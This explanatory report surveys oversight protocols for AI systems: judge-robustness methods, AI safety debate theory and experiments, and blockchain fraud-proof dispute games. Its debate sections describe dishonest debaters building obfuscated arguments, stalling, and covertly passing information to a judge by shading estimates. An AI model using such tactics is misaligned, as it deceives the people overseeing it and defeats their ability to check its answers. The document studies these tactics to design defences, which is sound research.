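The method adjusts an average over many comparisons, so it can't correct a single verdict or find an error that the judge missed. It also needs answers of varying length, because if a contestant always adds about the same amount of padding, the data can't show how often that contestant would win without it. A smooth curve would fit erratic scores like PAI-Judge's badly, and the regression can't use a comparison that has no verdict. The correction can also penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete.

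### Checking parts of an answer separately

Subramanian tested two ways of giving judges narrower questions. In the first, he showed the judge one response at a time with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response's calculations were right. In the second, he had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer in advance and asked the judge only whether the response's final answer agreed with it.

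On RM-Bench, elaborate wrong answers lowered the accuracy of pplx-decider, one of the stronger decision models, by 23 points without the checklist and by 10 with it. The reference answer worked better, eliminating the loss for both Jev and Kev-4B and raising Kev-4B's accuracy on elaborate wrong answers from 62% to 84%. Contestants also can't influence the reference by padding their answers, because GPT-5.6 writes it from the question alone.

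But a reference helps only when a question has one correct answer. On tasks about following precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. For most of the strongest decision models, the checklist did not significantly improve on a direct comparison.

With both methods, the judge still has to read the whole response, so they don't prevent overload. They can even cause it, because the guidance also takes up space. Chen and colleagues found that inputs combining long outputs with references and scoring criteria were especially likely to exceed the context window. When Qwen3-Max judged the structure of scientific surveys, it scored 80% with criteria, 82% with references and 50% with both.

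A stricter version would split a response into claims and check each one in a fresh request with only the relevant evidence. This would keep every input short, but the contestant would decide how many claims the judge must check. None of these studies tested this method. Khan and colleagues tried something related, allowing debaters to submit only quotations from the story, without arguments. Judges were much more accurate because a debater with the wrong answer had less room to mislead them.

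### More judges, or no verdict

Using several judges can average out random errors. In Khan and colleagues' debates, taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts cut errors by 19% but took three times as much judging compute. Carro and colleagues got a large gain from combining human votes, but increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Judges built on the same model probably share many weaknesses, so text that overloads one may overload them all.

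A judge can also decline to decide when its confidence is low. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but just 28% of the verdicts remained. AI judges' confidence can be less reliable. Khan and colleagues found cases where GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers, yet was more than 98% confident each time.

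Subramanian sent uncertain cases to a stronger judge. On one benchmark, pplx-decider passed 17% of the items to Claude Opus 5.5, and together they matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% at about a fifth of the cost. On another, no items went to Opus under Jev's confidence threshold, and accuracy stayed at 82.0%, compared with 90.5% for Opus alone. An organiser would therefore have to set the threshold using cases like the ones the judge will see.

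These tests involved no contestant trying to make the judge uncertain. One who could do so would send every case to the expensive judge.

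## Arguments that are cheap to make and expensive to refute

A judge that reads less is harder to overload. In some protocols from debate theory, the judge checks only one small claim, however large the question. But the honest debater still has to find the right claim to check, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument that takes little work to produce and an enormous amount to refute.

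### How a weak judge can settle a large question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original rules of debate. Two agents see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The approach rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

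In one example from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks its strongest reply instead of listing every advantage of both places, so the debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge only has to decide the last point on that path.

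The same approach works for a long calculation if the debaters keep splitting it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Each round, she has to divide the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | True count | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob picks |
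|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice's two counts must add up to her previous claim, so if that claim is false, at least one of the counts is false too. Bob picks a false one each round until the dispute is about a single number. The judge does four additions and checks whether 15 is prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. The same halving can settle a dispute over what a computer program did.

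Irving and colleagues describe the power of this method in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. Let H be the judge's procedure, which returns 1 if Alice should win. Alice can win on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge rules for her. If the judge's running time and the number of statements are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, then perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. A judge with only one adviser, and no opponent to contradict that adviser, can handle only NP, the class of problems whose answers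 are easy to check given a suitable proof.

A judge can settle some debates by reading only a small part of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats a computation as a circuit of simple logical steps, called gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, gives the position of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Any problem that debate can settle efficiently has a protocol in which the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Alice could add any amount of padding elsewhere in the transcript without giving this judge more to read.

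### Debaters with unlimited compute

These results make the judge's job easy by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues allow them "arbitrary computational power", and the 2026 result on the judge's reading makes the same assumption.

In the small prime game, Bob could count the primes in each half himself. If the range contained 2²⁰⁰ numbers instead, the judge would follow 200 rounds and then test one number, which is still easy. Alice could make up a false count instantly, but Bob would need an exact count to know which half is wrong, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

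Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped that skilled debaters could find the false branch without searching the whole tree.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this hope often failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of them wrong. The dishonest debater didn't know which step was wrong, and the honest debater, who knew that the conclusion was false, couldn't find the error either.

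A made-up example shows how lopsided the work can be. Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. She would support each of those with ten more, and so on for six levels, which gives a million claims at the bottom, exactly one of them false. During the debate, she writes out only the ten subclaims beneath each claim that Bob picks. That makes 60 subclaims, or 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens each.

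If Bob picks at random, he reaches the false claim in one debate out of a million. If he instead works through the bottom claims at 1,000 reasoning tokens each, he needs 500 million tokens on average to find it. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, Alice's argument costs 15 cents and Bob's search costs $25,000, an amplification factor of about 167,000. A budget of 10 million tokens would give Bob a 1% chance of finding the false claim.

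Alice's argument doesn't have to be long. Bob can read her 3,000 tokens for 3 cents. Most of his work comes from parts of the tree that neither debater has written out, so a limit on message length wouldn't help him. A player that recognises padding and decoys as irrelevant can spend less compute on them, but every step of an obfuscated argument bears on the question. The trick can work even if the judge understands every statement perfectly, so it doesn't depend on overloading the judge or on a preference for length.

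Barnes and Christiano give a simplified case from cryptography. A fast test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors, but finding them is believed to be far beyond current computers. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. An opponent who could always tell which one could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which nobody knows how to do in practice.

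They don't think this example would fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. An expert might sense that an argument took an oddly messy route, but that sense comes from experience with many similar problems and is hard to turn into an argument that a judge can check.

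Honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano counted more than 20 steps in one partly expanded honest argument and about 30 in another. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on an individual step, which they considered unreasonable. An argument that needs 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, is only 37% likely to be right as a whole. A dishonest critic can therefore say that a true argument must have a mistake in it somewhere, which is also what an honest critic says of a false one.

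The result then depends on the judge's default. A judge who accepts any argument unless someone finds an error will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who rejects a long argument whenever the opponent doubts it will also reject many true ones. Checking random steps doesn't help much, since nearly every step in an obfuscated argument is correct.

A dishonest debater could stall by repeating a question whenever it controlled the next step, so the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano had already fixed this cruder tactic by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next step. The penalty discourages stalling but doesn't deter obfuscated arguments, because they need no extra steps.

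Their evidence comes from human debaters, and they give examples instead of a success rate. They also didn't test systematically whether other experts could find the errors. But they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and the debater didn't need to know where the flaw was. Training could therefore produce these arguments without any plan to obfuscate, just as selection produced the distant opening move in 1997.

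They concluded that if debaters have limited compute, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough compute to verify. These conclusions cover a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The first fix is to make the dishonest debater write out its full reasoning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that limit the work of the honest debater and the judge, even if the dishonest debater uses unlimited compute. In the simplest form, one debater, Alice, writes out all her reasoning, the other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

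Bob no longer has to guess what lies in an unexplored branch. If the reasoning has T steps, he can check them all in about T units of work. Alice can't use the RSA trick, because ruling out every possible factor one by one would take her up to about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

The researchers prove a more general version for any problem that a program can solve in T steps with S units of memory, where some steps may ask for a human judgement. Leaving out constant factors, the work is:

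- **Honest debater:** T × log T
- **Judge:** S × log T
- **Human judgements:** a fixed number, however long the computation

If T is a million and S is a thousand, the honest debater does about 20 million units of work and the judge about 20,000. Another version covers problems in which Alice must first propose a solution, such as a contract, and then justify it. It works if people could in principle check the solution with a polynomial number of judgements.

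In the earlier example, Alice would now have to write out all million bottom claims. At 50 tokens each, this takes 50 million tokens, while Bob's search still takes 500 million on average. The amplification factor falls from 167,000 to 10, entirely because Alice has to write more. Complexity theory ignores a constant factor like 10, but in a contest between players with equal token budgets, it could still leave Bob unable to finish.

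Human judgements also vary, and allowing for this makes the judge's task much more expensive. Alice then states a probability for each step, and Bob can challenge any estimate. The theorem requires the final result to be insensitive to small errors in these probabilities. A change of δ in each human judgement's probability may change the final probability by at most K × δ. In the version that Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reproduce, the judge settles a challenge by drawing

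192 × d² × log 100

samples, where d is 150 × K rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million. If the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge has to ask for that judgement 20 million times. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is all the theorem promises, and a tighter proof might reduce it. But "constant" here doesn't mean small.

Holland and colleagues also show that debaters have some freedom even when the result is honest. Alice can shade her estimates slightly without losing, and so pass the judge information unrelated to the question. She can pass only a little at each step, but the total can grow with the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to check for persistent deviations across rounds, which gives the judge more work.

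The main limitation is that the full argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation that people can't check, while the version they can check is too long for the system to produce. For a large piece of software, the system would have to document why every line works and answer every plausible criticism. Recursion avoids this by expanding only the disputed parts, but it brings back obfuscated arguments.

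### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the error. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects a mistake in its main theorem.

Alice, the prover, says whether the original claim is true and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability of each subclaim and of each combination of answers. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round splits that subclaim in the same way, and a human judges the claim left at the end.

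In each round, Alice receives

weight × direction × (outcome − Bob's earlier estimate)

and Bob loses the same amount. The direction is +1 if Alice said the estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. In the last round, the outcome is the human judgement, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from a random draw based on Bob's new estimates, which tests whether they agree with his previous one. The weights grow towards the end, so that one late, correct objection can outweigh everything an honest Alice lost earlier.

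Suppose Alice again offers ten subclaims for a false conclusion. One is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. This fits his view that the conclusion is false, and it means each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one for the human to judge and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

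Alice also receives a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Bob was certain that her conclusion was false, so she doesn't get that reward either. If nobody can find the flaw, the prover now loses, which reverses the default that rewarded obfuscation.

A doubtful Bob could also defeat true arguments, so the guarantee for an honest Alice has a condition called ρ-stability. It requires that if each answer about a subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, ρ is 10 when a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, and about 4 when the majority of a large set of studies decides and two thirds of them support the claim. An honest Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and find at least one stable enough way to split the claim.

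The honest estimator's work is harder to assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists and that his work is at most a certain multiple of Alice's. For q subclaims per round, the multiple includes the factor

q × 2³ᑫ

because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers. This is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and almost 11 billion for ten. The multiple also grows with the depth of the debate and with the accuracy required. The protocol therefore suits arguments that split into very few parts at a time, and "comparable" effort in the theorem can still mean far more than any real player could afford.

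The proof also doesn't provide a usable way to build Bob. It adjusts his estimates step by step until Alice can't tell them from the truth, but each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find a similar strategy another way. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate because it ensures only that a dishonest Alice will do badly on average over many questions, not that she will lose on any particular one. That may be enough to teach a model honesty in training, but it is less reassuring if a single debate decides something important. True arguments that depend on every step being right can also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, since their protocol can't distinguish such arguments from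 obfuscated ones.

### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge what is left.

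The paper's example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If most of the 99 don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, because at most 49 can support it. Even without knowing which ones she is wrong about, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. Sensitivity is the inverse of that minimum chance, or about 3.9.

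| Papers Alice says support the claim | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Chance that a random pick is false | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

For other rules, Bob finds his probabilities by solving an optimisation problem called a linear program. He gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and makes the total as small as possible, while keeping the combined weight of every set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion at 1 or more. The smallest possible total is the sensitivity. A majority vote has a simple solution, with equal weights for all the papers Alice relies on. A complicated rule with many subclaims could be much harder to solve, because the program has a separate condition for each set of errors that would overturn the conclusion.

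If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob stays on the trail of the error with a probability of at least 1/ρ in each round. After d rounds, he catches her with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ

With 99 subclaims per step, six rounds and a limit of 4, each run of the debate has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching Alice. The organiser would have to run it about 19,000 times to catch her with 99% probability, and each run that reaches the bottom of the tree requires one human judgement. Searching the whole tree would mean checking more than 900 billion claims.

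Bob's job is much easier than in the earlier recursive protocols because he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to find the error, as in the original game, or produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. His strategy is the same whatever Alice does, and it works on every individual question. An honest Alice also wins against any opponent, as long as she can answer each subclaim correctly and has an argument within the limit.

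The million-claim argument needs all ten subclaims at each level, so its sensitivity is 10, and Alice loses in the first round if the protocol's limit is 4. She could stay under the limit by splitting the same argument into twenty levels of two claims, with a sensitivity of 2. But 2²⁰ is about a million, so Bob would still need around a million runs to have a good chance of catching her. An organiser therefore has to limit both the sensitivity ρ and the number of rounds d so that ρᵈ runs are feasible.

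This excludes many true arguments along with the obfuscated ones. A long mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, because it fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for such claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that a better protocol of this kind is impossible under its assumptions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge who is wrong with probability at most ε on either answer needs at least

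(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgements, even with an honest Bob to help. In the six-round example, 95% reliability takes at least 3,686. This is why the paper calls its protocol "instance optimal": apart from modest factors, no rival could do better on any particular question.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how, and assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. Further progress would need some knowledge of how judgements relate to each other. The paper also describes a July 2026 alternative by Chen, Kalai and Xi that uses one prover and no opposing debater, so there is no honest opponent to exhaust. Their method needs a computation that is fixed in advance, and either tolerance of a small share of wrong judgements or a special mathematical structure in the judgements.

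### What trained debaters have done so far

Experiments with trained models have used much simpler debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater spoke twice and could quote the story. The model trained against itself, and its reward was a GPT-4-Turbo judge's confidence in the answer it argued for.

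Training raised the model's estimated chance of beating an average version of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between the trained models. The researchers never rewarded accuracy directly, so learning to win made the debates more informative. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words. A model trained to argue without an opponent became more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

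The result supports debate, but not the mechanism the theory depends on, in which an honest debater wins by finding the flaw in its opponent's case. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation mattered. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two sets of speeches by models that had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as those with two.

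The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether debate helps a weaker judge produce better labels for use as training rewards. It did not train any debaters. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The study measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

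Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with having the judge hear only the proposer defend its solution. For the other two pairs, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither statistically significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

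In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked less when they had a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the debaters' claims instead. A judge like this would be easy to mislead with an obfuscated argument, because it might not check even the one claim that the debaters presented to it.

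Neither study tested for obfuscated arguments. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might discover them, but their setup gave debaters little opportunity to use them. The stories were a little over 10,000 tokens long, so an honest debater could refute an invented quotation or a false detail by rereading the text. The debates also didn't split claims into subclaims.

The May 2026 paper argues that the problem doesn't directly apply to its protocol, because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal, with particular differences in computing power. This is not very convincing, because Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates with many rounds and in free-form discussion. A better reason to expect little obfuscation in these tests is that one failing input can expose a faulty program, and a judge can check that input without following the rest of the argument.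 The proposers also had no training that rewarded them for making errors hard to find.

To detect obfuscated arguments, an experimenter would have to train the proposer to win, then compare how often the critic recognises a wrong answer with how often it can locate the error. If the critic still recognised most wrong answers but located fewer of the errors, the proposer would be learning to hide its mistakes. The judge's accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this, since a judge can be wrong for many reasons.

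## Dispute protocols that limit the honest side's work

Blockchain engineers face a problem much like the honest debater's. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public record that many computers check, which makes computing on it slow and expensive. Systems called optimistic rollups do the computing elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. Anyone can dispute a false result, and a program on Ethereum acts as the referee. The three leading rollups held over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

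An attacker who gets a false result accepted could steal that money. The referee can't be fooled about the step it checks, so the attacker has to stop the honest side from getting the dispute to that step. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a resource exhaustion attack, in which the honest side can no longer afford to take part, and a delay attack, which keeps the dispute from ending in a reasonable time. *Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) says the exhaustion attacker tries to win by "economically outlasting the defenders".

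### Halving the disputed stretch

The basic game comes from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). Two parties run the same program from the same starting point and report different results. Each result is a hash, a short fingerprint of everything in the machine's memory. The referee narrows the dispute by halving, as in the prime-counting debate in the previous section. It asks both parties for their fingerprints at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the parties first diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first half. The referee repeats this on the disputed half until one step remains, then checks that step itself.

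Narrowing a dispute over 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion) down to a single step by repeated halving takes 40 rounds, and doubling the length of the computation adds only one more. Splitting the disputed stretch into 16 parts each round would cut the 40 rounds to 10, but each message would then carry 15 fingerprints instead of one.

The honest party has run the whole program, so it can always tell which half is wrong by comparing its own fingerprints with its opponent's. Its work is roughly one or two runs of the program, plus the computation needed to take fingerprints along the way.

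Each side also has a chess clock, which runs only while that side has to move, and a side whose clock runs out loses. The moves take a few hours in total, but each clock allows about a week because an attacker might temporarily block the honest side's messages. Ethereum's users generally assume that people would step in before anyone could block messages for more than seven days. The dishonest side also gets a week and can delay the dispute by that long.

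### One attacker with 255 false claims

One attacker can enter a dispute under many names. The table assumes that it posts 255 different false results against one true result, with one-week clocks and no blocked messages. The delays for the two knockouts are calculated with Alvarez and colleagues' formula. Dave is a newer protocol described below.

| Arrangement | Matches for the honest side | Most at once | Longest delay |
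|---|---|---|---|
| All matches at the same time | 255 | 255 | 1 week |
| One match after another | 255 | 1 | 255 weeks |
| Naive knockout | 8 | 1 | 8 weeks, but the true result can lose |
| Permissionless Refereed Tournaments | 8 | 1 | 8 weeks |
| Dave, in groups of four | Up to 108 | 3 | 27 days |

Playing every match at once is quick but may take more computers than the honest side has. Playing them one at a time needs only one computer but could take almost five years. A knockout seems to avoid both problems, because the false claims eliminate each other and the honest side plays only eight matches.

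*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains why the simple version fails. An attacker can also submit the true result and then lose on purpose by giving false fingerprints during the halving. If the referee let the attacker represent everyone who submitted that result, the true result would be eliminated. If the referee instead put them all on one team, the members could disagree about every halfway point, and the referee would have to settle those disputes too. In the worst case, it would have to check every step of the computation.

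The same trick caused trouble for Arbitrum, a leading rollup that originally let each party play one match at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attack in which one player posts a false result while its confederates back the true one. The confederates then lose to that player one by one, as slowly as possible, before any honest party gets a match. With N players, this delays the result by roughly 2N weeks. Arbitrum responded by restricting disputes to a list of approved parties.

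Nehab and Teixeira's solution makes each player commit to the whole computation at the start, not just the result. The player combines the fingerprints of all the intermediate states into a single "computation hash". Every later move must come with a short proof that it matches this hash, so a player that starts with the true history can't misrepresent it later. The player can still stop responding, but then anyone else can make the next move, because the referee judges claims the same way regardless of who defends them.

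A test of this protocol used a computation of about 10 billion instructions and set one honest program against 300 dishonest ones. The honest program won in nine rounds, which took 128 minutes on a shared 48-core machine. The dishonest programs falsified data but didn't stall, so the test gives little evidence of how long an attacker could drag out a real dispute.

Taking a fingerprint after every instruction would be too slow, so the test took one every 2²⁴ instructions, about 17 million, and ran smaller tournaments to settle what happened in between. This is efficient for the honest side but gives an attacker many more matches to stall. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that a dispute could last 16 weeks with two levels of tournament and eight false claims in each, or 27 weeks with three levels and four false claims in each.

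### One delay budget for the whole dispute

Knockout tournaments are slow because the time limit resets for every match. An attacker can block messages for only a week in total, but the referee can't distinguish a player who is stalling from one whose messages are blocked, so it allows the full week again in each round.

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) spreads that week over the whole dispute. With the recommended settings, a round lasts 18 hours and gives each player eight hours of slack. The referee gives a mark to any claim that runs out of time and eliminates it only after 21 marks. An attacker has to block the honest side for at least eight hours to give it one mark, so 21 marks would take 168 hours, the entire week. A false claimant that stalls in every round collects the same marks even though nobody is blocking it.

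The referee groups claims with similar numbers of marks. If the attacker could choose the groups, it would let half of its claims collect all the marks and keep the other half unmarked, which would make Dave about as slow as the older tournaments.

Nehab and colleagues list three resources that the honest side might run out of: money for transaction fees, computing power and money for deposits. With groups of four, the honest side never plays more than three matches at once, however many false claims there are. Against 255 false claims, it plays at most 108 matches over 36 rounds. Against about a million, 4,096 times as many, it plays at most 141 matches over 47 rounds, and the delay rises from 27 days to 35.

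These delays are not fully proven. For N claims in groups of G, with elimination after K marks, the theorem guarantees fewer than

13K + log_G N + 2√(K × log_G N)

rounds. With 256 claims, that is about 295 rounds, or seven months. The figure of 36 comes from the slowest strategy that a computer search found. The search covered every possible strategy, but only for up to 4,096 claims and with K between 9 and 12, whereas the recommended K is 21. Nehab and colleagues think the pattern holds for larger values.

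### Making the loser pay

Deposits shift the cost of a dispute to the attacker. Each claimant puts down money that it gets back only if its claim is true. The suggested deposit in the Dave protocol is 3 ether, Ethereum's currency, so an attacker who made a million false claims would lose 3 million ether. Nehab and colleagues estimate that the honest side would need about 7 ether for fees and 3 for its own deposit, and would get all of it back.

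The honest side must be able to pay its costs upfront, because repayment at the end doesn't help a party that runs out of money halfway through. Protocols differ greatly in how much money this requires. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a later post by Dave's designers, compares four protocols under an attack that costs the attacker a million ether.

| Protocol | Deposit per claim | Honest side's expenses | Delay |
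|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism's protocol | 0.08 ether | 1,000,000 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 ether | 150,000 ether | 1 week |
| Permissionless Refereed Tournaments | 1 ether | 1 ether | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 3 weeks |

The three weeks for Dave seem to assume a variant with shorter rounds, whose worst case its designers have conjectured but not proved.

Under BoLD, which replaced Arbitrum's original protocol in February 2025, the honest side disputes all the false claims at once, so adding more doesn't prolong the dispute. BoLD relies on large deposits to limit their number. Arbitrum recommends 3,600 ether to post a result, worth about $9 million in late 2024, and smaller deposits of 555 and 79 ether for the finer levels of a dispute. With these deposits, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every $1 the honest side spends, so defending against a $1 billion attack would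 take about $155 million. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a million-ether deposit just to open a challenge, which Arbitrum considers unreasonable. Honest parties can pool their money without trusting each other.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, objects that the comparison uses a version of BoLD with several levels. Shoup helped design BoLD, so both sides of this argument have a product to defend. In a single-level version, if the attacker has a budget T, each deposit is B and each match costs P, the honest side needs at most

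(T / B) × P + B

A small deposit lets the attacker make more claims, while a large one is harder for the honest side to afford. The deposit that minimizes the honest side's total is B = √(T × P), which makes that total 2√(T × P). With a million ether for T and Shoup's estimate of 1.3 for P, the deposit is about 1,140 ether and the honest side needs about 2,280. That is far below the 150,000 in the table but still hundreds of times more than with Dave.

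Shoup also points out that an attacker may want only the delay. In the faster variant of Dave, a single false claim with a 3-ether deposit delays withdrawals by an extra 1.75 days, even if nobody blocks any messages. Shoup puts the cost to users at about 1.4 ether in an ordinary week, 24 if the attacker targets one very large withdrawal, and 200 if everyone is trying to withdraw at once. The suggested deposit deters the attack only in the ordinary case. A deposit therefore has to cover the harm from the delay as well as the honest side's expenses.

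In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the winner of each match receives part of the loser's deposit and can spend it in the next round, so an honest party needs the same starting capital no matter how many challengers it faces.

Shoup suggests another limit, in which the honest side stops playing matches after about ten false claims and publishes one cryptographic proof of the whole computation. This would cap its total cost at about 1.8 ether. Some newer systems skip the matches and rely on such proofs. *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) reviewed two of these systems and, according to Cartesi, the company behind Dave, found them vulnerable to exhaustion too. The review did not cover Shoup's proposal.

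### Paying to block the defender's moves

An attacker can also spend its money on using up the defender's allotted time. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a different computer, called the proposer, chooses what goes into each block. Berger and colleagues analyse an attacker who bribes proposers to leave out the defender's moves.

In their basic model, the defender makes an offer for each block, and the attacker sees it and decides whether to match it. Whoever wins the block pays its own offer. The defender has to get N moves into T blocks. With a defender's budget of D, the attacker can guarantee a win only if its own budget is at least

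D × (T − N + 1) / N

If the attacker in a BoLD dispute has $10 billion, roughly the value it could steal from Arbitrum, the defender needs about $12 million. A dispute takes at most about 60 moves, and a week has about 50,000 blocks. The defender can offer $200,000 for every block and will pay only 60 times, while the attacker has to match that offer 49,941 times to stop the defender from completing its moves within the week.

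The defender has this advantage because the clock is long. By the same formula, shortening the clock from a week to a day would raise the defender's budget to about $84 million, while halving the number of moves would lower it to about $6 million. Having fewer moves also makes the protocol faster.

Real proposers make the attack harder. Berger and colleagues estimate that 2% of them use default software that includes the highest-paying transactions, so the attacker would have to fill the whole block at about 60 times the defender's price. This cuts the budget the defender needs to $5.6 million. If 20 proposers could each insist on including a move, the basic requirement would fall below $1 million. The model doesn't cover an attacker who starts several disputes at once, which BoLD allows.

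### What carries over to AI debate

A limit on the number of rounds applies directly to AI debate, since each extra round gives a debater another chance to pad, stall or set a decoy. Dave's single delay budget does too, because a debater that stalls early has less time left for later rounds. If each round came with a new allowance, both sides would have a reason to use all of it every time.

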